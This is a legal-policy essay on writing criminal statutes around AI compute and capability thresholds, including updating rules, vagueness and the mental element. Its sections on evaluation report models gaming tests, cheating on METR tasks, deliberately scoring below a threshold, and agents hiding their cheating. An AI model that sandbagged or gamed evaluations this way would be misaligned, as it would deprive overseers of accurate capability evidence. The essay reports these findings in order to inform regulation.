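The bill sets no maximum for the threshold, so an official who disliked the Act could raise it to 10^28 and exempt almost every developer from the Act's requirements, including the emergency orders. A court could review the regulation against the criteria, but that might take a year or more. Congress could limit each increase to, say, a factor of five. It should also correct the clause, which repeats the faulty reference to "subsection (l)" described earlier.

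The EU's approach is more flexible. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and can raise or lower the number. It does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. The Act sets no timetable or formula for these changes.

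Other legislatures kept the decision to themselves. Under S.2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), legislators removed that power, along with a requirement for independent audits, to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but the number will change only if the Legislature passes another statute.

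| Law or bill | Who changes the threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years, then 180 days' notice |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either | When necessary |
| S.2938 | Energy Department proposes, Congress approves | Either | None fixed |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly advice | Either | None fixed |
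| AI Kill Switch Act | Market prices and the Secretary of Homeland Security | Either | Continuous, with yearly updates to the definitions |
| Export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Developers of open models | Up only | On release of a stronger open model |

The withdrawn export rule in the last row was part of the Biden administration's framework for AI exports. It required a licence to send abroad the parameters of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret. The threshold started at 10^26 operations. The rule left out open-weight models, and the Commerce Department said it would not control closed models less powerful than the best open one. If a company had released a very strong open model, the effective threshold would therefore have risen without any official acting. This made some sense, since controlling a secret model achieves little when anyone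 can download a better one. But a foreign company could have moved an American criminal threshold by publishing a model, and exporters would have had to judge which of two models was more powerful. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A legislature could also tie the number to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues describe a threshold set one order of magnitude below it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that a definition of this kind would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, whereas a fixed number would cover more every year. Erben and colleagues object that developers couldn't plan around a moving threshold and that the leading companies might announce or withhold figures to influence it. For a criminal offence, the secrecy is worse than the uncertainty, because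 a company whose liability depends on a rival's unpublished total can't work out whether it is committing a crime. A regulator would at least have to convert the ratio into a published number.

Erben and colleagues compare an automatic ratio, periodic reviews and continuous assessment by a specialist body, and tentatively prefer the last. A permanent staff would notice a sudden improvement sooner than a committee that meets every two years. Erben and colleagues accept that developers might be covered unexpectedly, which is tolerable if it leads to an assessment but much less so if it leads to a prosecution.

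### A threshold in dollars

The $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that also earn at least $500 million a year from the systems the bill covers, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The $100 million refers to computing power, valued at current market prices as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines them. At $3.38 an hour, $100 million rents an H100 for about 29.6 million hours, enough for 4.3 × 10^25 operations at 400 trillion operations a second.

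The Secretary's choice of price can move the threshold by a factor of five without any change to the law. Some marketplaces rent H100s for $1.49 an hour, which would put the threshold at 9.7 × 10^25, while Amazon's price works out at around $7.50, which would put it at 1.9 × 10^25.

A threshold set in dollars allows more computation over time, because newer chips do more work for the same money. If operations per dollar increase by 40% a year, $100 million will buy 1.2 × 10^26 operations in three years. That suits a law meant to cover the companies with the largest budgets, but not one meant to track a fixed danger. With methods improving sixfold a year, a capability that takes 4.3 × 10^25 operations today would take 2 × 10^23 by then, so the threshold would be about 600 times higher than the computation needed. Cheaper hardware and better methods don't cancel out, since both make a given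 capability easier to reach.

Prices can also rise. The median price of an H100 was about $3.00 an hour in August 2025, when $100 million bought 4.8 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 would have been outside the definition that summer and inside it a year later, only because the price had risen. The bill has only civil penalties, so this is mostly a nuisance. A drafter who used the definition for a criminal offence should fix the price on the day training starts and have the regulator publish the equivalent number of operations every year.

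### Fifty years at $10,000

Cash reporting shows what happens when nobody updates a threshold. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, and it has never changed. Consumer prices had risen about sevenfold by 2023, so an adjusted threshold would have been roughly $73,000. Banks file more than 20 million reports a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in December 2024 that adjusting for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in recent years.

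Inflation also widened the structuring offence, because the $10,000 threshold never changed. When Ratzlaf bought his cashier's cheques in 1988, $10,000 was worth about $3,500 in 1972 money. Each year more shopkeepers came within reach of the offence, including some whose accounts the IRS later seized, though Congress never voted to include them. As training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold would likewise bring universities and small companies within reach of the law.

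The reporting threshold is widely recognized as out of date, but raising it has proved difficult, partly because investigators find the reports useful. Senator John Kennedy's STREAMLINE Act, introduced in October 2025, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. Congress has not passed the bill, and the threshold is still $10,000.

Indexing a compute threshold would be much harder than indexing a dollar amount. The government publishes a price index every month, and economists argue only about tenths of a percentage point. The equivalent for AI would be g, the yearly gain in training efficiency, which experts place anywhere from 2 to 50 or 200. A threshold of 10^26 that was automatically divided by 6 each year would fall to 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. If the true rate had been 3, that would be eight times too low, and people could go to prison for building models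 that the legislature never thought dangerous. Because g is so uncertain, someone has to review the evidence and decide how far to lower the threshold.

### What criminal law requires of a moving number

Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has used compute thresholds to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain, it prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological, and requires notice of others from 10^23. A wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison under the emergency-powers statute on which the rule rests. The crime is making the investment, and an agency set all three thresholds.

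American courts have long allowed agencies to write rules that carry criminal penalties set by Congress. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), shepherds had grazed sheep in a forest reserve without the permit that the Agriculture Secretary's regulations required. The Supreme Court upheld the charges because Congress had made it a crime to break the regulations and had fixed the punishment, so the Secretary was only filling in details.

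*Touby v. United States* (1991) is closer to a moving threshold. Congress had let the Attorney General temporarily ban new designer drugs without the usual lengthy procedure. The Toubys were convicted of making a drug banned this way and argued that only Congress could create the crime. The Court unanimously rejected their argument. It didn't decide whether Congress must give more precise guidance when the rules are criminal, because this statute was precise enough either way. The Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, weigh three factors set out in the statute and give 30 days' notice, and the ban expired after a year unless extended by six months. Defendants could also challenge the ban at their trial, which the FRONTIER Act may not allow for people charged with breaking an emergency order.

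The Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress may delegate authority if it supplies an "intelligible principle". Some justices want a stricter test, and Justice Gorsuch objected in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) to letting the Attorney General decide whom a criminal statute covered. The statute should therefore state the threshold's purpose, the evidence that justifies changing it, and how far it can be raised or lowered. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold is easy to defend because it can only remove people from the law's coverage.

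Fair notice mostly requires publication and time. Publishing a threshold in the Federal Register legally counts as notice to everyone, but developers need time to redesign their projects. Erben and colleagues estimate that companies plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, and that training takes 2 to 6 months. A 180-day delay before a new threshold takes effect would let most runs already under way finish, though it wouldn't help a company that had just signed a contract for chips.

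The Constitution also forbids punishing conduct that was lawful when it happened. Suppose the regulator lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations on 1 July, and a developer has used 5.5 × 10^25 by 20 June. Under a ban, the developer can't be guilty of exceeding the new threshold before it took effect. Whether it may continue to 7 × 10^25 in July is less clear, and the statute should settle that. A registration duty raises much less difficulty, because the state can require the owner of an existing model to register it from July and punish a refusal that happens after that date. The Supreme Court accepted something harsher in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), when it let Georgia ban the possession of alcohol that the owner had bought lawfully before the ban.

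A developer that failed to register a model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations might argue that its offence disappeared when the regulator raised the threshold to 2 × 10^26. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for breaking a wartime price rule that the government had since revoked. European law tends to favour the accused, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles defendants to a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. Legislators in either place could avoid the argument by stating in the statute what happens to earlier breaches.

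### A rule for changing the number

These requirements fit together best if the threshold starts a duty to register or test. A possible updating clause would read:

1. The threshold is 10^26 operations. The regulator reviews it every year and publishes the evidence.
2. The regulator may raise it by up to a factor of five in any year, on finding that models near the threshold do not present the risks listed in the Act.
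3. The regulator may lower it, but never below 10^25, on finding that a model under the threshold has shown one of the listed dangerous capabilities. A lower threshold takes effect after 180 days.
4. In an emergency, a lower threshold may take effect after 30 days. It expires after a year, and a defendant may contest it at trial.
5. A model that exists when the threshold falls must be registered within 90 days. Nobody commits an offence by having trained it.
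6. Raising the threshold does not excuse an earlier failure to register.

The third point requires evidence about actual models because the estimates of g are too uncertain to support a criminal rule. The drawback is that somebody must build and test a dangerous model below the line before that evidence exists. The low registration line suggested earlier therefore matters, because the regulator can use it to identify which models to test.

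The floor of 10^25 operations corresponds to about $23 million of rented computing at August 2026 prices, which keeps most universities and small companies outside the law for now. It also limits what the clause can do, because if methods improve sixfold a year, a capability that first appears at 10^26 operations will need fewer operations than the floor after about 15 months. If they improve 16-fold a year, this happens after about 10 months, and a regulator that took six months to gather evidence and then gave 180 days' notice would lower the threshold two months too late.

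## Using a capability threshold as the trigger

Even a regularly updated compute threshold will miss a dangerous model trained with very little compute. A capability threshold can cover that model because it depends on what the finished model can do, not on how the developer made it.

The distilled student in the earlier example had a total of 2 × 10^25 to 2.25 × 10^26 operations, depending on what the rule counted. A capability threshold doesn't require choosing between those totals. If the student can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, it is above the threshold, while a phone assistant that can't do this is below it, even if both were distilled from the same teacher. A capability threshold also doesn't go out of date as training methods improve, as a fixed compute threshold does.

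The Institute for Law & AI recognises this advantage but points to two drawbacks. Capabilities are far harder to measure than compute, and developers generally can't measure them until they have trained the model. This makes it awkward to ban the development of models above a capability threshold, because a developer might commit the crime before anyone could know. However, developers save copies of a model during training and can test them, so a drafter could make it a crime to use, release or continue training a model after a test has shown that it exceeds the threshold.

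### Capability thresholds in two federal bills

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S.5061, is part of a package of bills from July 2026. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says it would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The bill contains no compute figure. The provider of a covered model would have to give the National Security Agency access to it at least 21 days before release. A provider that failed to do so, and didn't correct the failure within seven days of a notice, would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

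A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop and periodically review tests to decide which capabilities count. But the definition of a covered model doesn't mention those tests, so a model that scored below the Board's level could still be covered if a court thought it performed well at a dangerous task. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't delay the duty to provide access. Covering a model only once it reaches a level the Board has published would fix both problems.

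King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm analysis, adds that the bill has no process for settling disagreements over test results. A provider can contest whether it must register its model, but the fine applies only to the duty to provide access.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses both capability and compute thresholds. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the version introduced on 23 September defines superintelligence by capability and "advanced AI" as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The permanent ban depends on the capability definition, while the temporary pause and the federal charter that companies would need afterwards depend on compute. A distilled model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore be illegal to build yet fall outside the review that might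 discover it.

The bill's third category is "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them, but Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes restrictions, and Stan calls self-modification a warning sign, so a drafter should check which consequence the bill's text attaches. A ban could apply long before superintelligence exists, because current language models can already bluff in a card game, and a programming agent with access to its own configuration files can change how it works.

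### What US law requires of the wording

A criminal statute is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that enforcement becomes arbitrary. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that punished contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because employers had to guess what either term meant. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to produce "credible and reliable" identification, mainly because each officer could decide what counted.

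Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a statute is vague when it is unclear which fact the prosecutor must prove, not when that fact is merely hard to prove. If a law prohibits releasing a model that scores above 80% on a named test, expert disagreement about whether a model scored 79% or 81% is an ordinary problem of proof. If the law instead prohibits releasing a model that "matches human performance", the parties must first argue about what to measure.

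Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses, because businesses can take legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means (*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, 1982). In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court refused to strike down the criminal part of an antitrust law as vague, although guilt depended on a judgment of degree. The leading AI developers are few and have plenty of lawyers, so a court might not strike down a definition merely because it was unclear in some cases. But under the same cases, courts tolerate less vagueness when the penalty is criminal.

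*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a useful warning for drafters. A federal law gave longer sentences to people with three convictions for violent felonies, including crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and decide whether it was risky enough. The Court held that this test was too uncertain, even though some crimes clearly qualified. It did not object to juries judging the risk of what a defendant had actually done.

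### "Match or exceed human cognitive performance"

The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of fields, but it doesn't specify which humans. A language model can already translate more languages than almost anyone, yet it still does worse than a good specialist in many fields. Existing products may be near or above the threshold if the comparison is with an average adult, but they would be far below it if the comparison is with the best person in each field.

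The later definition, which Common Dreams quotes, requires a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". This is better, because a system that only equals people is not superintelligent in the usual sense. But "most" still depends on how the domains are divided. If a model beats people in six domains out of ten, and someone splits one of the other four into three, the model now beats people in six out of twelve, which is half rather than "most".

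Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, but evaluators could test for component skills, such as whether the system can break into computer networks or copy itself to new machines. The statute would have to list those skills. Otherwise a jury would have to predict how a hypothetical catastrophe would have unfolded, which is close to the exercise the Court rejected in *Johnson*.

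### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The 3 September summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed capabilities. This is sensible, because a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and outsiders with access to its parameters might remove that training in an afternoon. A test that recorded only the refusals would miss what the model could do. President Biden's 2023 executive order used almost the same phrase, and added that a model counted even if its developer supplied it with safeguards.

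This test is hard to apply because someone has to imagine a modification that nobody has made. The same modification might be easy for a company with 10,000 chips and impossible for a student with a laptop. Warner's bill omits the word "easily". Read literally, it would cover almost any model, because enough further training could teach most models something dangerous.

These changes would make the terms more precise:

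| Wording | What it leaves open | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| "Human cognitive performance" | Which people, and with what time and tools | The median score of experienced professionals, given the same time and tools |
| "Most domains" | Which list of domains | At least 15 of 20 fields named in a schedule |
| "Can easily be modified" | By whom and at what cost | After changes that cost less than $100,000 and use published methods |
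| "High levels of performance" at risky tasks | Which tasks and what score | A published score on a named test of, for example, finding software flaws |

The numbers are illustrations, and each would need evidence behind it. Precision also has drawbacks, because a schedule of 20 fields can omit the one that turns out to matter, and a developer could train a model to do badly in six of them to stay below the threshold.

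A regulator should therefore maintain the schedule, but the statute must explicitly give it that power. Until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute it administered. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a law on "small electric motors". The Energy Department took this to include motors of up to three horsepower, manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower wasn't small, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today the court would probably decide for itself which reading was better. An explicit power to define the term avoids most of the risk that a court will reject the regulator's definition, although changing a regulation still often takes several months to several years.

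### One model and three results

Even a precise definition depends on the measurement behind it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon" by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, having the model attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

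In June 2026 METR published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts. Suppose a legislature had prohibited the release of models with a time horizon above 24 hours:

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | Release under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | Lawful |
| Left out of the results | 71 hours | Unlawful |
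| As a success | More than 270 hours | Unlawful |

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 24 hours. It solves eight honestly, fails six and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Leaving the cheating out gives 8 out of 14, or 57%, and counting it as success gives 14 out of 20, or 70%. Only the first figure is below 50%. This choice can change the time horizon much more than the success rate, because METR has few very long tasks and the curve is uncertain at that length. METR didn't consider the June figures robust. It also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, so it couldn't reliably tell whether a model had crossed a legal threshold of 24 hours.

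Each way of scoring is defensible. A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring program hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to, and exploiting the flaw is itself a skill that worries people. A statute that set the threshold only as "a time horizon above 24 hours" would have the defect described in *Williams*, because the parties wouldn't know which of the three numbers the prosecutor had to prove. The regulator could require evaluators to fix the flaw and run the task again. If it can't be fixed, the law could require added safeguards when any of the results is above 24 hours, and allow a criminal charge only when all of them are. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have needed safeguards, but its release would not have met the threshold for a criminal charge.

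### Models that recognise a test

A capability test also works only if the model is trying, and a model that recognizes a test could hold back. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

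A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) used a setup resembling a legal threshold. Models took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had a reason to do well and 34% after reading the warning. The setting was contrived and arithmetic is not weapons design, but the model did keep its score below the threshold.

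Evaluators can partly counter a model that hides an ability by briefly training it on correct answers before testing it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability. The method works only if evaluators can train the model and already know what a correct answer looks like, so it is least useful for abilities that no human has.

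Models can also interfere with a test more directly. The Hugging Face breach mentioned earlier began in a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents were looking for the answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. On either account, a court would have trouble relying on that exercise as a measure of capability.

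### Thresholds that developers declare

California's SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that defines the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. These duties apply only to developers that train above 10^26 operations, so SB 53 doesn't solve the distillation problem for developers that train below that level.

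OpenAI's framework has two levels. "High" roughly means that a model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" that it could create new ones. OpenAI has often applied "High" as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached it, as it did for biology and chemistry in 2025 and for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was "Critical" in cybersecurity. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release with the most advanced cyber functions restricted.

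For 25 days, the best available description of Astra was that it might have reached the Critical level. Throughout that period, it would have been unclear whether an offence covering a model that "has reached" that level applied to Astra. If the offence applied as soon as the developer couldn't rule the level out, the date would have been clearer, but the developer would have controlled it through what it tested and announced.

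Companies can also change the consequences of reaching a threshold. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its February 2026 policy dropped that promise, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. If breaking a framework were a crime, Anthropic could have narrowed the crime by rewriting its own policy.

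### The allegation against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging work, once a model reached "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" but did not put those particular safeguards in place.

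OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when "High" cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Critics answered that the company should have changed the text before the release instead of explaining it afterwards.

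OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning, but the public had no way to check. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but in a criminal trial they tend to resolve serious ambiguity in the defendant's favour, and here the defendant would have written the ambiguous text. A prison term for breaking a declared framework would therefore reward companies for writing vaguely. It would also fall hardest on the most cautious developer, because if two companies released equally dangerous models with the same safeguards, only the one that had promised more would have committed a crime.

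### What a prison term would encourage

Suppose it became a crime, punishable by ten years in prison, to release a model without the promised safeguards once it had reached the developer's own "Critical" level. The people who run the tests would then be producing evidence against their own executives, and the executives would have three ways to reduce their risk.

If crossing a capability threshold triggers criminal liability, companies could try to avoid it by testing less. A company that never tests whether its model can find serious software flaws has no report for a prosecutor to use. A company that does test could instead give the model few attempts and no tools, which would produce a lower score without any false statement.

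Developers could delay declaring that a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's precautionary ratings in 2025 and 2026 led to some extra safeguards and some publicity. If the same announcement could start a criminal investigation, its lawyers would want conclusive evidence first, and a developer can go a long time without being able to confirm or rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

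Or they could loosen the wording. Adding "and long-range autonomy" to a threshold takes three words and can exempt a whole generation of models.

No law has yet tied prison sentences to a declared capability threshold, so the effects can only be predicted. Anthropic weakened its promise without any threat of prison, which suggests that competition alone can do much to weaken such promises. Criminal liability can also make executives more careful, because an officer who risks prison for releasing an untested model will ask to see the test results. But the effect depends on what the law punishes, and punishing a bad test result discourages testing.

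### Using compute to trigger the tests

The legislature could instead punish the failure to test. The developer's best protection would then be to run the tests properly and report them accurately. A compute threshold can set a clear point at which this duty begins, and the capability results then determine what else the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler favour this combination, and the EU AI Act partly follows it by requiring providers to evaluate models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

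For an offence, the steps could be:

1. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations registers it and has it tested before releasing it or using it widely inside the company.
2. An outside evaluator, chosen or approved by the regulator, runs published tests on a version without safeguards. The evaluator may fine-tune the model and give it tools.
3. If any reasonable way of scoring the results puts the model above the capability line, the developer must add the safeguards that the regulator's rules list for that capability.
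4. If every reasonable way of scoring puts it above the line, the regulator may issue a written finding, which the developer can challenge in court. Releasing the model without approval after that is a crime.
5. The regulator may order tests of a named model below 10^25 operations if there is evidence that it is dangerous.

A person could be imprisoned for knowingly skipping the tests, falsifying the results, or releasing a model despite a finding that it crossed the capability threshold. The last offence would still depend on the threshold, but only after someone other than the developer had applied it and told the developer the result.

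Outside evaluators make it harder for a developer to test less or score its own model generously. The yearly audit that the FRONTIER Act would require of large developers is too infrequent for this, because a company can train and release several models between audits. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason not to find problems, so the regulator should appoint the evaluator and collect the fee from the developer.

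Testing must also have a time limit. King & Spalding notes that Warner's bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished after 21 days. For a criminal statute, the simplest rule is that the developer may release the model when the period ends, unless the regulator has extended it, which it may do only once and with written reasons. The developer has then done everything the law required, and an understaffed agency can't block a model by failing to test it.

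Declared thresholds would still be useful under this scheme, because developers often notice new dangers before regulators write a test for them. Two rules would protect these thresholds from the incentives described above. A developer's precautionary rating should not be admissible as evidence that the model had crossed the legal threshold. When a developer loosens its framework, the old wording should still apply to every model it had already begun to train, so that it cannot weaken its commitments just before a release.

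The fifth step is the weakest because a small model distilled for one dangerous field may be trained with 10^24 operations or fewer, and the regulator can't order tests of a model it doesn't know about. Lowering the first threshold to 10^23 would bring in many harmless models and overwhelm the evaluators. The regulator could instead lower the testing threshold only for models trained mainly on biological data. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for those models and 10^26 for all others.

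## Setting the mental element and proving the crossing

A prosecutor who charges someone with failing to register a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has to prove how much computation the training used. The prosecutor must also prove the mental element, meaning whatever the statute requires the accused to have known or intended. Courts have almost no experience with offences based on computation, but they have plenty with crimes that depend on the weight of a drug.

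### Knowledge of weight in drug cases

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute a controlled drug, and the sentence depends partly on the weight. Distributing 500 grams or more of a mixture containing methamphetamine carries at least ten years in prison. Judges used to decide the weight at sentencing, using a more-likely-than-not standard. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) extended the rule to facts that raise a minimum sentence.

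Those decisions settle who decides the weight, but not whether the dealer must have known it. The Ninth Circuit answered that question for the federal courts of the western states in *United States v. Collazo* (2020). The five defendants worked for a member of the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang that sold heroin and methamphetamine in Californian prisons. The trial judge had asked the jury whether the weight was reasonably foreseeable to each defendant or fell within the scope of what he had agreed to. The appeal court held, by six votes to five, that this instruction was wrong. The jury must find the weight, but the prosecutor need not show that the defendant knew, intended or foresaw it.

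The majority relied mostly on the text, which uses "knowingly" in the sentence that makes distribution a crime but doesn't repeat it in the provisions on weight. It added that someone who knowingly deals in drugs isn't innocent, whatever the amount. Every other federal appeals court to consider the question had reached the same result. The five dissenters thought that once weight counts as an element, the usual presumption of a guilty mind should apply to it too. The Ninth Circuit's *Determining Amount of Controlled Substance*, a model instruction for trial judges, now requires the jury to agree unanimously on the weight and states that the defendant need not have known it.

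### Why a threshold offence is different

This rule fits AI cases badly, though prosecutors would like to use it. A drug dealer who misjudges the weight has still committed a crime, but a developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and doesn't register it has not, so only the number of operations makes the developer's conduct criminal.

The Ninth Circuit recognised this distinction, which comes from Supreme Court cases. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a foreign student lost his immigration status after his university dismissed him, then fired guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from having guns. The Supreme Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew he was in that group, because possessing a gun is otherwise innocent. Courts presume that Congress means to require a guilty mind for each fact that makes innocent conduct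 criminal. They usually presume the same when a statute doesn't mention knowledge, as in *Staples v. United States* (1994), where the accused said he didn't know his rifle could fire automatically.

If a statute punished anyone who "knowingly trains an unregistered model with more than 10^26 operations", a court would probably require proof that the accused knew the total was above 10^26. It might require the same proof even if the statute left out "knowingly". A legislature that wants a different rule has to say so clearly.

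The drug rule would suit a second, higher threshold. Suppose knowingly failing to register a model carries five years in prison, rising to ten if the model used more than 10^27 operations. Someone who knowingly hides a model that used 1.2 × 10^27 is already committing a crime, so it would be fair to impose the longer sentence without proving that they knew the exact figure. The jury would still have to find that the total exceeded 10^27. The Supreme Court applied the same requirement, from *Apprendi*, to criminal fines in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), which involved a fine for each day a company stored mercury without a permit. If an AI law set a criminal fine for each day a model went unregistered, the jury would have to decide how many days that was, and so roughly when the model crossed the threshold.

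### Four options and two defendants

A legislature has four options for the mental element that applies to the amount of compute. It can require none, so that crossing the threshold is enough. It can require recklessness, meaning that the accused was aware of a serious risk that the total would cross the threshold and took that risk without good reason. It can require knowledge, meaning that the accused was aware of the crossing or practically certain of it. Or it can require purpose, meaning that the accused wanted to cross the threshold.

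Two people at the same company show the difference. A research lead plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations. The model is still improving near the end, so she extends the run by 25%, to about 1.13 × 10^26. Nobody updates the spreadsheet. An executive approves the budget, which covers the extension, but never sees a count of operations. The company doesn't register the model.

| Mental element for the amount | Research lead | Executive |
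|---|---|---|
| None | Guilty | Guilty, if the law makes her responsible for the filing |
| Recklessness | Guilty if she saw a serious risk of crossing | Guilty if someone had warned her that the run was close |
| Knowledge | Guilty if she worked out the new total or was practically certain of it | Not guilty, unless she deliberately avoided finding out |
| Purpose | Not guilty, because she wanted a better model | Not guilty |

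Purpose is the wrong test for this offence because hardly anyone wants to cross a legal threshold for its own sake, so nearly every defendant would be acquitted. Purpose does suit the anti-structuring clause drafted earlier. That clause needs no separate rule about knowing the total, because anyone who divides a run to prevent a report believes that the undivided run would require one.

American courts sometimes convict executives without proof that they knew of the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into a food warehouse. But the offence was minor, and he was fined $250 in total. Applying the same rule to an offence with a five-year sentence would send people to prison for errors in counting compute, which are common in this field.

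Recklessness is more appealing because it covers the research lead who extends a run and refuses to think about the total. But everyone who trains near the line knows there is some risk of crossing it, so a recklessness test, like the ban discussed earlier, would push careful developers to stop well short. It would be acceptable for a civil penalty, where a wrong guess costs only money.

That leaves knowledge as the best test for a prison term. The research lead knew the planned total and the length of the extension, and a jury could infer that she added them up. She could answer that the cluster had been running slowly and that she thought this offset the extension. If the jury believed this might be true, it would have to acquit her.

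The knowledge test is easier to apply to a duty to register than to a ban, because the law can set a deadline that starts when the developer learns of the crossing. The EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. Under a similar American rule, the research lead could extend the run on Monday, find the error on Friday and file the following week without committing an offence.

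### People who prefer not to know

If the offence requires knowledge, executives have a reason to avoid learning whether a threshold has been crossed. The usual answer is the doctrine of wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its own product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the company as knowing that it was causing infringement, because it believed this was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law.

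If the head of infrastructure tells the executive that the run has probably passed 10^26, and she asks him to leave the total out of her reports, a jury can treat her as knowing that the run crossed the threshold. The jury can't do this if the subject never came up, even if a more curious executive would have asked.

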